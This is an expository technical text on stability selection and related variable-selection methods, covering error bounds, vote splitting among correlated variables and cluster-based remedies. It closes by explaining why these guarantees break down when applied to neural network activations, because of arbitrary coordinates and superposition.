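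The theorem gives no value for the threshold. Its formula also gives an α below 0.12 in every case it covers, whereas Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend values between 0.2 and 0.8 in practice. The theory therefore explains why random penalties help, but does not cover the recommended settings. In the vitamin experiment, the randomised lasso with α = 0.2 ranked all six real genes above every shuffled one.

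Bolasso, which Francis Bach introduced in 2008, is an earlier method related to stability selection. It runs the ordinary lasso on bootstrap samples, keeps only the variables selected in every one, and fits the final model to those. Werner (2022) notes in *Loss-guided Stability Selection* that this amounts to a threshold of 1. Bach proved that Bolasso finds the right variables when p stays fixed and the penalty shrinks at a particular rate as the data grow. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that it may keep irrelevant variables if the penalty is too high, because a variable like X₃ passes even a threshold of 1.

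### Complementary pairs

Shah and Samworth (2018, first published in 2013) removed both assumptions in *Variable selection with error control*. They changed the sampling slightly by always running the base method on both a random half of the data and the other half. The original bound applies to the average over all possible halves, which is impossible to compute in practice, while their bound holds for any number of these pairs, even one.

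The larger change is in what counts as an error. Let θ be a small probability, and call a variable rarely selected if the base method picks it with probability at most θ on a fresh sample of n/2 observations. Shah and Samworth proved that

E[rarely selected variables kept] ≤ θ/(2π − 1) × E[rarely selected variables picked in one run]

If each run selects 50 of 1,000 variables, θ is set to the average selection chance of 5%, and π = 0.6, the factor is 0.05/0.2 = ¼. The procedure keeps at most a quarter as many rarely selected variables as a single run would pick. With θ = q/p, the right-hand side is at most q²/((2π − 1)p), the same number as before.

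The proof is also the same, except that it no longer has to show that each variable in question has a chance of at most θ of being selected, because that is now true by definition. The only remaining requirement is that the observations are independent draws from one source.

However, the guarantee limits the selection of variables that the base method rarely picks, which are not necessarily the irrelevant ones. Suppose a useless base method always selects the first 20 columns of the table, whatever the data. Those columns have a selection frequency of 1 and pass every threshold. No rarely selected variable gets through, so the guarantee holds. The lasso can have a milder bias of this kind. If the variables are not on a common scale, it favours those with large values, because they need only small coefficients.

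The five trackers in the earlier example are no longer errors either, since the lasso selects them every time. Hofner and colleagues defend this by arguing that a variable so strongly correlated with the relevant ones is hard to regard as noise. That is reasonable for prediction, where a tracker can substitute for the variable it tracks, but less helpful to a laboratory that wants to know which gene to switch off. Conversely, the exclusive-or coins would count as errors if a lasso-based procedure kept them.

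Shah and Samworth also bound how many frequently selected variables the procedure leaves out, but only for thresholds below ½. The bound on wrongly kept variables needs a threshold above ½, so no single threshold gives both guarantees.

They also derived tighter bounds. Markov's inequality is exact only if a variable's share of double selections is always either zero or 2π − 1. In simulations, this share was usually near zero, and higher values were steadily less likely. If its distribution has a single peak, the limit in the first example falls from 0.5 to 0.17 with 50 pairs. A stronger assumption about the distribution's shape, called r-concavity, lowers the limit further, though the analyst must compute this lower limit numerically.

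The tighter bounds matter when data are scarce. On colon cancer data, Shah and Samworth repeatedly used 50 tissue samples to select genes and then classified the other 12. With q = 8 and a limit of 0.5, the original bound allowed an average of 1.1 genes and the classification error was 21.7%, while the r-concave bound allowed 5.1 genes and the error was 15.8%. With stricter settings, the original bound usually left no genes.

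### Random subsets of observations and variables

Stability selection draws random observations and Ho's method draws random variables. Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014), in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, do both:

1. Divide the observations at random into L groups of equal size.
2. Divide the variables at random into K subsets of about equal size.
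3. Run the base method on each of the L × K blocks, using only that block's observations and variables.
4. Repeat T times. A variable's selection frequency is the number of times it was selected, divided by LT.
5. Keep the variables whose frequency reaches the threshold.

With L = 2 and K = 1, this method is the same as complementary pairs. Unlike Ho's method, it considers every variable exactly once with each group of observations. The blocks are small, so the method needs little memory and can run in parallel.

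Random lasso, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2011, is another combination and is easily confused with the randomised lasso. According to Beinrucker and colleagues, it first runs the lasso on bootstrap samples to estimate each variable's importance, then runs it on random subsets of the variables, in which important ones are more likely to appear. The iterative version of RaSE uses a similar second stage.

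Beinrucker and colleagues used a toy model to study why small subsets of variables might help. Each variable has a true score, and the base method picks the variable with the highest total of true score and random error. In their simulation, a tenth of the variables had a true score of 2 and the rest had 0. A subset of one variable leaves no choice, so the pick is wrong 90% of the time. As the subset grows, the pick is wrong less often at first.

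Whether adding more variables to the subset improves the pick depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the pick keeps improving. If extreme errors are more common, as with a Cauchy or Student's t distribution, a large subset almost always contains a useless variable with an error far above 2. Beinrucker and colleagues proved that, in this case, the pick becomes no better than a random draw as the number of variables grows. There is then a subset size at which the pick is most often right. They consider extreme errors plausible when the scores are t-statistics from few observations.

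The model is very simple, as they acknowledge. It picks one variable, treats the errors as independent and has no interactions. It also keeps the share of useful variables fixed as the total number of variables grows, whereas adding more genes to a study may add no useful ones.

In experiments with 500 observations and 1,000 variables, 20 of them relevant, Beinrucker and colleagues counted how many relevant variables ranked in the top 20. Standard stability selection did not consistently beat a single lasso run, contrary to what Meinshausen and Bühlmann had found. The results probably differed mainly because the two studies ranked the lasso's variables differently. Meinshausen and Bühlmann ranked them by the order in which they entered the model as the penalty fell. Beinrucker and colleagues let the lasso select more variables than needed and ranked them by the size of their coefficients,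 which worked better. Where stability selection did beat the lasso, using smaller groups of observations and smaller subsets of variables usually improved it further, until they became too small.

They also tried the method on 6,000 images of handwritten digits, described by 48,416 variables that were strongly correlated and often informative. A greedy base method selected 1,000 variables, which were used to train a standard classifier to recognise the digits. After 200 rounds of training, the error was 3.3% without variable subsets, 2.5% with six subsets and 2.7% with ten. After 1,600 rounds the gap was smaller, with an error of 2.0% without subsets and 1.8% with ten. Ho expected random subsets to help in these conditions, where many variables can replace one another. The test measured only prediction.

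### Which guarantees cover subsets of variables

The false-positive bounds that Beinrucker and colleagues proved cover smaller groups of observations, but only for K = 1, when every run sees all the variables. Under assumptions like the original ones, and if πL is a whole number, an irrelevant variable passes with probability at most

(L(1 − π) + 1) exp(−L · D(π, q/p))

where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two probabilities are. With eight groups, 1,000 variables, q = 20 and a threshold of ½, the limit is about 0.19 false selections, at a threshold where the original bound does not apply. The catch is that each run sees only an eighth of the observations and so finds it harder to tell relevant variables from irrelevant ones. In simulations the bound held in most cases, but not for two kinds of correlated variables when q was small.

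The guarantee is hard to extend to subsets of variables because its proof squares the chance of selection, which requires the two halves of the data to give independent results. In this algorithm, both halves in a round share one division of the variables. Suppose the lasso selects an irrelevant variable whenever the relevant variable it tracks is in the other of two subsets. This happens in about half of the rounds, and both halves then select the irrelevant variable. The chance of a double selection is therefore about ½, while squaring would give ¼.

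Randomly dividing the variables separately for each half would solve this. Meinshausen and Bühlmann allow the base method to be random, so dividing the variables, running the lasso on every subset and pooling the results can count as one run of that method. Their bound then applies if their two assumptions hold for this combined method, with q as the total number of variables selected across all subsets.

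Ho's way of drawing subsets would not work with this bound, because each variable is available in only about half of the runs. A variable's selection frequency would therefore be at most about ½, and the bound needs a threshold above ½.

Variables that matter only in combination face the same obstacle under any random division. With K subsets, the two exclusive-or coins fall in the same subset about once in K rounds. Apart from chance selections, even a perfect base method would select them only in those rounds, so their selection frequency would be about ½ with two subsets and about ⅛ with eight. They could still rank above the irrelevant variables, as they do in RaSE, but they would fail a threshold of 0.9. A high threshold therefore makes interactions harder to find when the variables are divided into subsets.

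*Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (Liu and Zheng, 2026) offers a different guarantee for random subsets of both observations and variables. Its method, LAMPS, trains many models, each on a small subset. It measures a variable's importance by how much the prediction error increases when every model that used the variable is left out of the average prediction. LAMPS then repeats the process, drawing important variables more often, up to a probability of 0.8. At the end, it selects the variables whose probability of being drawn exceeds 0.4.

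Liu and Zheng proved that this finds exactly the right variables if the variables are independent and the models are accurate enough on average, among other conditions. The result extends to variables that act through interactions. Unlike the bound for stability selection, it does not give an expected number of false selections. By default, each pair of variables is drawn together at least 50 times on average in each round, so the number of models must still grow as (p/m)², where m is the number of variables per model.

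### Choosing the settings

The bound links three quantities: the threshold π, the number q selected per run and the limit on E[V]. Hofner and colleagues advise fixing the limit and one of the other two, preferably π, and calculating the third. For a limit of one false selection, the largest values of q are:

| Number of variables | π = 0.6 | π = 0.75 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
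| 1,000 | 14 | 22 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 70 | 89 |

The analyst should then check that q is large enough to include all the variables that might be relevant. The selection frequencies add up to at most q, so the procedure can select at most q/π variables. If q is 4 and π is 0.6, it can select at most six. If a limit of one expected false discovery makes q too small, the analyst can raise the limit, which Hofner and colleagues note may be higher than one. Each subsample must contain half of the observations because the proof assumes this size.

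Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that any threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 gave similar results, but others have found the choice more important. Werner adds that on noisy data the procedure may keep no variables, and may select relevant variables less often than irrelevant ones. Werner's alternative tries a range of thresholds and keeps the list of variables that predicts best on held-out data. This avoids empty lists but no longer limits false selections in advance.

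### Newer variants

Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, show how cautious the original method can be. They simulated 100 data sets with 200 observations and 1,000 variables, 20 of them relevant. The cross-validated lasso found about 14 relevant variables and more than 50 irrelevant ones. Stability selection usually selected no irrelevant variables, even when its target allowed several, but it found far fewer relevant ones than the lasso did.

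The original method scores a variable by its highest selection frequency at any penalty. Melikechi and Miller instead average (2f − 1)³ over the range of penalties, where f is the frequency at each penalty and values of f below ½ count as zero. Since 2f − 1 is at most the share of splits in which both halves select the variable, its cube is at most the chance that this happens in all of three splits picked at random. For an irrelevant variable, the bound then includes (q/p)⁶ instead of (q/p)². With p = 1,000, 50 splits and 20 variables selected at a given penalty, the value falls from q²/p = 0.4 to about 0.0002.

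The gain depends on a new assumption, that an irrelevant variable has at most a (q/p)⁶ chance of being selected by both halves in three different splits. This would be the case if the three splits used separate data, but they reuse the same observations, so a variable that happens to be correlated with the response in this sample is likely to do well in all three. The assumption can therefore hold only if irrelevant variables are selected less often than the average variable. It fails when no variable is relevant, because the average variable is then irrelevant too. The main simulations, in which the number of false selections was usually close to the target, all had at least ten relevant variables.

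The new method kept ten proteins and the original kept four when applied to measurements of 125 proteins in 351 men with prostate cancer, with a target of one false selection. On the colon cancer data, with a target of ½, the new method kept 16 genes and the original kept one. Melikechi and Miller found published links to the disease for all of them. These links would be stronger evidence if they were known to be rarer among the genes and proteins left out.

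Another variant handles responses that nobody can observe. A doctor may want to know which patient characteristics change the effect of a drug, but no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. *Causal Stability Selection* (2026) repeatedly uses one part of the data to estimate the effect for each kind of patient and the rest to select the characteristics that explain it.

### Knockoffs and the false discovery rate

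Knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2014, control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false selections in the list. For each variable, the analyst generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other variables but is made without using the response. A model then scores the originals and copies together. An irrelevant variable is as likely to score below its copy as above it, so the number of copies that score higher by a wide margin estimates the number of irrelevant originals that do. If 40 originals outscore their copies by at least some margin and three copies outscore their originals by at least as much, the estimated share of false selections among the 40 is (3 + 1)/40 = 10%. The guarantee concerns truly irrelevant variables, here meaning those that add no information about the response once all the others are known, and it holds with any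 predictive model. However, as Liu and Zheng note, the analyst must know the joint distribution of all the variables to make the copies. Stability selection does not require this, but its limit on selecting truly irrelevant variables requires exchangeability.

The copies are random, so a second set can produce a different list from the same data. Sun, Cai and Zhong (2025), in *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control*, repeat the procedure many times and combine the variables' importance scores into one ranking. They prove that the resulting list stabilizes as the number of repetitions grows, and that with enough data the method controls the false discovery rate without losing power.

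Reporting how often each variable was selected across such runs is simpler, but it can mislead. *The stable false discovery rate* (Ramdas, 2026) gives an example with ten relevant variables and 90 irrelevant ones that are selected either all together or not at all. Each run selects all 100 variables with probability 10% and otherwise only the ten relevant ones, so its false discovery rate is 9%. If 12 of 120 runs select everything, each irrelevant variable has a frequency of 0.1. The frequencies of the irrelevant variables then add up to 9, against 10 for the relevant ones, which is 47% of the total reported. Over many data sets, the irrelevant variables' share averaged 20%, twice the target of 10%.

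Runs that select more variables have more influence on raw selection frequencies. Dividing each run's selections by the number of variables it selected before averaging corrects for this. Raw frequencies are safe to use if every run selects the same number of variables and controls its own false discovery rate. Stability selection can meet the first condition by fixing q, the number of variables selected per run, but the lasso does not ordinarily control the false discovery rate in each run.

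Ramdas also checked whether findings that survive many analyses are more likely to be confirmed in new patients. Ramdas ran 120 analyses of 7,129 gene measurements from 38 people with one of two kinds of leukaemia, varying the patients included, the statistical test and the treatment of weak signals. Each analysis selected between 178 and 951 measurements, and only 66 were selected every time. In a separate group of 34 patients, the same kind of analysis confirmed 5.5% of the measurements with adjusted frequencies of up to a quarter, and 51.3% of those above three quarters.

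## What goes wrong when measured variables are correlated?

Correlated variables can make stability selection discard the most important cause in the data. Several measurements of one cause carry much the same information, so each run needs only one, and different runs select different ones. Each measurement therefore has a low selection frequency, even though every run selects one of them. Statisticians call this vote splitting.

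### Three copies of one cause

Suppose that the risk of a disease depends strongly on blood pressure and weakly on age, and that three nurses have each measured every patient's blood pressure with a small error. When run on a random half of the patients, the lasso first selects whichever reading fits best in that half. It leaves out the other two because they barely improve the fit.

If the lasso picks one of the three readings at random in each run, each has a selection frequency of about ⅓. Suppose it also selects age in 80% of runs. With a threshold of 0.6, stability selection keeps age and discards all three readings, whereas a single run of the lasso would have kept one. More runs only bring the three frequencies closer to ⅓. Lowering the threshold below ⅓ would keep the readings, but the bound on false selections holds only for thresholds above ½.

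### Dividing the variables at random

Random subsets of variables can separate the copies. If the method of Beinrucker and colleagues divides the variables into three random blocks, each of the other two readings has a ⅓ chance of landing in the same block as the first nurse's reading. This gives three cases:

| Other readings in the same block | Probability | Chance that the lasso picks the first nurse's reading |
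|---|---|---|
| None | 4/9 | 1 |
| One | 4/9 | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/9 | 1/3 |

The selection frequency is therefore 4/9 + 2/9 + 1/27 = 19/27, or about 0.70, and all three readings pass the threshold of 0.6. (The calculation places each reading independently. Blocks of exactly equal size make almost no difference when there are many variables.)

With m copies and K blocks, each copy's selection frequency is (K/m)[1 − (1 − 1/K)^m]. For ten copies, this is only 0.29 with three blocks, and it would take nine blocks to exceed 0.6.

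Using more blocks also raises the selection rate of variables that are only correlated with the cause. Suppose collar size has no effect on the disease but is loosely correlated with blood pressure, and the lasso selects it whenever its block contains none of the three blood pressure readings. This happens in (2/3)³, or 30%, of rounds with three blocks, but in 70% with nine, so collar size would pass the selection threshold too.

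Blocks do not solve the problem of correlation in every case either. In simulations, they usually helped where stability selection already beat the lasso. That happened more often when only neighbouring variables were strongly correlated than when variables across the whole table were correlated.

### Every relevant variable, or the fewest that suffice

Whether collar size belongs on the list depends on what the list is for. Sutera and colleagues distinguish the all-relevant problem, which is to find every relevant variable, including those that others could replace, from the minimal-optimal problem. The minimal-optimal problem is to find a smallest set of variables such that, once they are known, the remaining variables add no information about the response. No member of that set can be dropped without losing information.

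If the three readings were identical, there would be three smallest sufficient sets, each containing age and one reading. If every combination of values is possible, there is only one such set, and it contains exactly the strongly relevant variables. The nurses' readings fit the second case. Their errors are independent, so the average of all three readings is more accurate than any one of them, and all three belong in the set. With few patients, though, the gain from a second or third reading may be too small to detect, and an analyst who wants a short list will keep only one.

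An auditor looking for proxies of a protected attribute needs to find every relevant variable. Suppose a lender's credit score does not use ethnicity, but postcode, surname and first language all carry information about it. A smallest sufficient set might contain only postcode. If the lender deletes postcode and retrains the model, the new model can recover much of that information from surname and language. Ordinary stability selection could do worse, because vote splitting might leave all three variables off the list.

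The full list does not show which proxies the current model uses. The auditor can find out by changing one input at a time, but this test would miss a proxy that the model ignores now and would rely on after retraining. A smallest sufficient set suits a hospital that wants to predict risk from as few measurements as possible. For prediction alone, redundancy does little harm, and Ho thought it helped random subspace forests.

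### Cluster stability selection

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that vote splitting can make stability selection rank variables in the wrong order. In their example, the response is

y = βZ + X₃ + noise

where Z and X₃ are independent and β is slightly above 1, so Z matters more. The analyst cannot observe Z, only two proxies, X₁ and X₂, each equal to Z plus a small independent error.

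As the penalty falls from a high value, variables enter the lasso's model one at a time. One of the proxies enters first, say X₁. X₂ then explains little of what remains of y, so X₃ enters next. Faletto and Bien proved that, as the data grow and the proxies' errors shrink at a suitable rate, it becomes nearly certain that one proxy enters first and X₃ second, with each proxy equally likely to be first. If each run selects the first two variables to enter, the selection frequencies approach ½ for X₁, ½ for X₂ and 1 for X₃, even though either proxy alone predicts y better than X₃ does.

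The theorem covers a narrow set of cases. If Z were much more important than X₃, the second proxy could enter before X₃, and the votes would no longer split in this way. The result on stability selection also requires more than 80,000 observations. Simulations with 200 observations are better evidence that the problem matters in practice.

Cluster stability selection, the remedy that Faletto and Bien propose, counts a vote for any member of a cluster as a vote for the whole cluster:

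1. Divide the variables into clusters, so that each cluster holds variables thought to measure the same thing. A variable with no close relatives forms a cluster of its own.
2. Run the lasso on random halves of the data, using the original variables.
3. For each cluster, compute the share of runs in which the lasso selects at least one member, and keep the clusters whose share passes the threshold.
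4. Replace each cluster with a weighted average of its members, and use these averages for prediction.

The cluster of three blood pressure readings has a selection frequency of 1, compared with 0.8 for age. The weights in step 4 can be equal, proportional to each member's selection frequency, or zero for all but the most frequently selected member. Averaging the readings reduces measurement error. If blood pressure has variance 1 and each reading's error has variance 0.25, one reading leaves 20% of the variance in blood pressure unexplained, and the average of three leaves 7.7%. Keeping only one reading gives a shorter list of variables but less accurate predictions.

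Shah and Samworth's bounds still hold when clusters replace individual variables, however the analyst forms the clusters. But errors are then counted by cluster, so an irrelevant variable in the same cluster as a relevant one is not counted as an error.

Faletto and Bien tested cluster stability selection on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 200 observations and 100 variables. Ten variables were proxies for a hidden cause whose coefficient was 1.5, and each had a correlation of 0.9 with it. Ten others had weaker effects of their own, with coefficients from 1 down to 0.32, and 80 were noise. Stability selection ranked many of the weaker variables above every proxy, and for most model sizes it predicted worse than the lasso alone. Cluster stability selection predicted better than both, even when it kept only one proxy, but it had the advantage of being given the correct clusters.

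At most model sizes, ordinary stability selection also gave the most consistent lists across the 1,000 data sets, because it mistakenly left out the proxies nearly every time.

In a test on real data, Faletto and Bien predicted the flowering time of 1,058 strains of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant, from 1,000 genetic variants. Neighbouring variants are often strongly correlated. The researchers estimated the clusters from the correlations and repeated the analysis on 100 random splits, holding out 212 strains for testing each time. The cluster method with frequency-based weights gave the most accurate model. Models with 20 to 35 coefficients predicted best, and among these the averaging versions also gave the most stable lists. The comparison favours the averaging versions somewhat, since an average of many variants counts as one coefficient.

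### When clusters do not fit

Cluster stability selection requires known or estimated clusters, but some kinds of redundancy don't form clusters. Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, simulate a variable that is almost exactly the sum of four independent ones. Any four of the five variables nearly determine the fifth, yet no two have a correlation above about 0.5. An analyst who looks for highly correlated pairs will therefore find no cluster, and putting all five variables in one cluster would treat four separate causes as one.

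Their alternative, feature subspace stability selection, needs no clusters. ("Subspace" here has its geometric meaning, the set of all weighted sums of some columns.) It measures the share of a variable's variation that a weighted sum of each run's selected variables can reproduce, then averages that share over the runs. Each blood pressure reading scores close to 1, because every run selects a reading that nearly reproduces it. The method scores a set of variables by the weighted sum of its members that the runs reproduce worst. A set with two readings scores badly because a run that selected only one cannot reproduce the difference between them.

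The method then looks for sets that pass the threshold but would fail it if any other variable were added. In the example, it would return three sets, each containing age and one of the readings. The sets are short, and together they include every reading, which an auditor looking for proxies would want.

In one simulated data set with a threshold of 0.8, stability selection kept no variables and had a test error of 17.38. The cluster method kept eight variables and had an error of 9.20, while the new method kept 12 and had an error of 0.32. The advantage was much smaller in a second simulation, which Zhang and colleagues repeated 500 times. With the lasso as the base method, all three methods had a test error of 0.19, the same as the lasso alone. The lasso alone averaged 4.5 false selections, compared with 1.1 for stability selection and 0.9 for the other two methods. This count treats selecting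 a close substitute for a relevant variable as mostly correct.

Vote splitting did appear with best-subset regression, which looks for the best-fitting set of a given size. The error was 0.34 for stability selection, 0.26 for the cluster method and 0.19 for the new method. Best-subset regression alone also had an error of 0.19, so the new method reduced false selections without improving prediction. The harm from vote splitting therefore depends on the base method and on how many variables each run selects, since a lasso run with a low penalty can select several copies at once.

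Stability selection seldom selected anything when applied to measurements of 1,111 gene probes from 189 breast tumours. Two of the genes, H3F3A and EIF5B, have a correlation of 0.974, so neither would easily reach a high selection frequency.

Another remedy is to remove the correlation before selecting. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (Nouraie, Smith and Muller, 2025) ranks the variables by how well they seem to predict the response, then replaces each one with the part that higher-ranked variables cannot explain. The highest-ranked blood pressure reading keeps all its information, and the other two are reduced to measurement error. The list of selected variables becomes more stable, but the ranking decides which correlated variable represents the group. Because the ranking uses all the observations before the random halves are drawn, a high selection frequency doesn't show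 that the same variable would rank first in new data.

### Importance scores in random forests

Correlation also distorts the importance scores of random forests. It can lower the score of a real cause and raise the score of a variable that has no effect.

The first distortion resembles vote splitting. When Breiman's importance measure shuffles one variable and leaves a near-copy intact, the model can still rely on the copy, so the error rises little and the variable gets a low score. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derived a formula for a simple case. If two variables each have correlation τ with the response and correlation c with each other, and all three are jointly normal with variance 1, each variable has importance

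2(τ/(1 + c))²

With τ = 0.6 and c = 0.9, this is 0.20. An independent variable whose correlation with the response is only 0.4 has importance 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, so it ranks above both.

The formula assumes a model that has learned the true relation between the variables and the response. In such a model, a variable with no effect has zero importance, however strongly it is correlated with a real cause. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues, 2010) reports simulations in which actual forests fell short of this. The response was a weighted sum of 12 variables plus noise, and the first four variables had pairwise correlations of 0.9.

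| Variables | Coefficient | In the correlated group? | Correlation with the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 5 | Yes | 0.82 |
| x₃ | 2 | Yes | 0.80 |
| x₄ | 0 | Yes | 0.79 |
| x₅, x₆ | −5 | No | −0.36 |
| x₇ | −2 | No | −0.15 |
| x₈ to x₁₂ | 0 | No | 0.00 |

x₄ has no effect of its own, but it is correlated with x₁, x₂ and x₃, so it is far more strongly correlated with the response than x₅ is. Considered alone, it appears to have a coefficient of 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8. A tree's first split is chosen by considering each variable alone, as Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) point out in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, so trees often split on x₄. Shuffling x₄ then raises the error, and it scores higher than the other variables with no effect.

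The distortion shrank when each split could choose among eight variables instead of one or three, since x₁ or x₂ was then usually available as a better choice. When none of the 12 variables affected the response, correlation barely changed the scores.

A variable with no effect on the response can even rank first in importance. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated y = X₁ + X₂ + noise with three further variables that had no effect. X₁ and X₂ had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and every other pair had a correlation of 0.8. They measured a variable's importance by how much splits on it reduce the variation in the response. Over 1,000 runs, the three variables with no effect had the highest average importance, because each has a covariance of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 with y, while X₁ and X₂ each have 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. When Fröhlich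 and colleagues raised the correlation between X₁ and X₂ to 0.8, the covariance of each with y rose to 1.8, and X₁ and X₂ ranked first.

The right correction depends on which of the two goals the analyst has. Strobl and colleagues shuffle a variable only among cases that are similar on the variables correlated with it. This removes much of the importance that x₄ gets from its correlation with x₁ and x₂, which suits a search for the smallest sufficient set. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) instead proposes leaving out all the correlated variables while computing a variable's importance, so that near-copies no longer lower one another's scores. That suits a search for every proxy, but it would also give x₄ a high score. Nicodemus and colleagues do not always consider the high scores of correlated variables a bias. In genetics, for instance, a harmless variant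 with a high score can lead researchers to the harmful one beside it.

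## Why do the guarantees fail on a neural network's internal activations?

A layer's activations form the same kind of table as gene measurements, so an analyst can run stability selection and random subset methods on them. The guarantees for these methods assume that each column is a quantity someone wanted to know about, that few columns matter, that the irrelevant columns are interchangeable, and that the rows are independent. Gene data fit some of these assumptions only loosely, and activations can violate all four. An analyst can account for dependence between rows by splitting them differently. Violations of the first two assumptions are harder to fix because those assumptions depend on the layer's coordinates, which may be arbitrary.

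### Arbitrary coordinates

A coordinate of a layer may have no meaning of its own, unlike a variable such as blood pressure, which means something before anyone fits a model. *Toy Models of Superposition* explains why using word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a language model's input. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that read the embeddings by M⁻¹, the two changes cancel. The model gives the same outputs, but the embeddings have different coordinates. The claim "coordinate 7 matters for refusals" can therefore be true of one model and false of another that gives the same output on every input.

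Coordinates that an analyst could replace in this way form a non-privileged basis. The residual stream of a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) also has such a basis. This stream is the running sum that carries information between layers. Learned dictionaries have a related ambiguity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that many dictionary features differ between training runs, while the subspaces they span recur.

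### One concept spread over a whole layer

Take a layer with d coordinates h₁, …, h_d that are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the response be

y = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_d)/√d

which is a direction spread evenly over the layer. A model with only q of the coordinates can predict only their part of the sum, and that part accounts for a share q/d of the variance of y. It makes no difference which q coordinates the model has.

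Now suppose the response is an interaction, the product of two such directions at right angles, for example the sum above and a second sum in which half the terms have a minus sign. A model with q coordinates can do little better than multiply its two partial sums, which explains about (q/d)² of the variance. With d = 4,096 and q = 410, the model explains about 10% of the variance for a single direction and 1% for the product. The table compares these responses with ones that depend on only one or two coordinates.

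| Response | Average share explained by a random subset of 410 | Variation between subsets |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | 10% | 100% for one subset in ten, 0% for the others |
| One evenly spread direction | 10% | 10% for every subset |
| Product of two coordinates | 1% | 100% for one subset in 100, 0% for the others |
| Product of two evenly spread directions | 1% | About 1% for nearly every subset |

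Concentrated and spread responses have the same averages, but random subset methods depend on the variation between subsets. If the response is a single coordinate and each group has enough subsets, RaSE will nearly always keep a subset that contains that coordinate. If the response is spread evenly, chance determines which subset scores best in each group, so on average every coordinate appears in about 10% of the kept subsets. Drawing more subsets would not help in this case, because there is no good subset to find.

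A rotation can turn a response that depends on one coordinate into one that depends on many. With two coordinates, a rotation by 45° (with one axis flipped) gives h₁′ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and h₂′ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, which are again independent and normal with variance 1. The response y = h₁ becomes y = (h₁′ + h₂′)/√2, and the next layer still computes the same y if its weights change to match. In 4,096 dimensions, there is a rotation whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64, which spreads each original coordinate evenly over all the new ones. The layer still encodes the same information, but a subset method that would have found the right coordinate before the rotation no longer finds anything.

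Stability selection has the same problem. Each coordinate has a correlation of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with the spread response, and chance alone typically produces correlations twice that size in a sample of 1,000 inputs. Some coordinates will be selected more often than others by chance in any one sample, but by symmetry they all have the same expected selection frequency. That frequency is 10% if each run of the lasso selects 410 of them, and 100% if there are enough data for the lasso to select them all.

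The bound on false selections still holds here, but only because every coordinate is strongly relevant, which leaves no irrelevant ones to select. The full list of relevant variables and the smallest sufficient list are therefore both the whole layer. Keeping the bound at one false selection with a threshold of 0.9 limits runs to an average of 57 coordinates. The procedure can then keep at most 63, which would explain 1.5% of the response.

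Real activations are neither independent nor exactly normal, and few concepts will be spread perfectly evenly across coordinates. If the coordinates are independent, then for any direction with weights w₁, …, w_d whose squares add up to 1, the share of the variance that a subset explains is the sum of its squared weights. Selection therefore depends on how concentrated the weights are. When they are spread out, an ordinary regression on the whole layer can still recover all 4,096 weights from enough inputs, but the result is a direction that no short list of coordinates can replace.

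### More concepts than coordinates

Under superposition, a layer holds more concepts than it has coordinates, so no rotation can give each concept its own coordinate.

In one experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a small network had to compress five features of different importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Rarer features interfere less, so the network could store more of them in overlapping directions.

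In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If one of them lies along the first coordinate, that coordinate carries the five features with weights 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Because the coordinate is relevant to all five, an analyst who learns that a method selected it still doesn't know which feature it stands for. Rotating the pentagon changes the weights, but two coordinates can't separate five features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a version in which all features are equally important, and they still have to overlap once the network represents more of them than it has coordinates.

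A response may depend on only a few concepts even when each concept involves many neurons. The assumption that few variables matter can then hold for the concepts but fail for the neurons.

### What the lasso gains from good coordinates

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, showed how much a method can gain when the coordinates are the right ones. A learning method is rotationally invariant if applying the same rotation to all training and test inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. Rotationally invariant methods include ridge-penalised logistic regression, most support vector machines, anything that starts with principal component analysis on unscaled data, and neural networks trained in the usual way from initial weights that favour no direction. Methods with a lasso penalty, ordinary decision trees and most selection methods are not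 rotationally invariant.

Ng proved that every rotationally invariant method does badly on some easy problem, in which the response is 1 exactly when a single feature exceeds a threshold. The method needs a number of training examples proportional to the total number of features, while a good selection method needs a number proportional only to the logarithm of that total. In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, logistic regression with the lasso penalty still had a very low error with 1,000 features, while the ridge version approached the 50% error of guessing.

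*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) explains that if the inputs favour no direction, a rotationally invariant method has the same expected loss on every rotated version of a problem. It therefore can't do better when the response depends on one coordinate than when it depends on a thousand. The same applies to interactions. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, for the exclusive-or of two unknown coordinates out of d, any rotationally invariant method is wrong at least 3% of the time if it has at most d/log² d examples.

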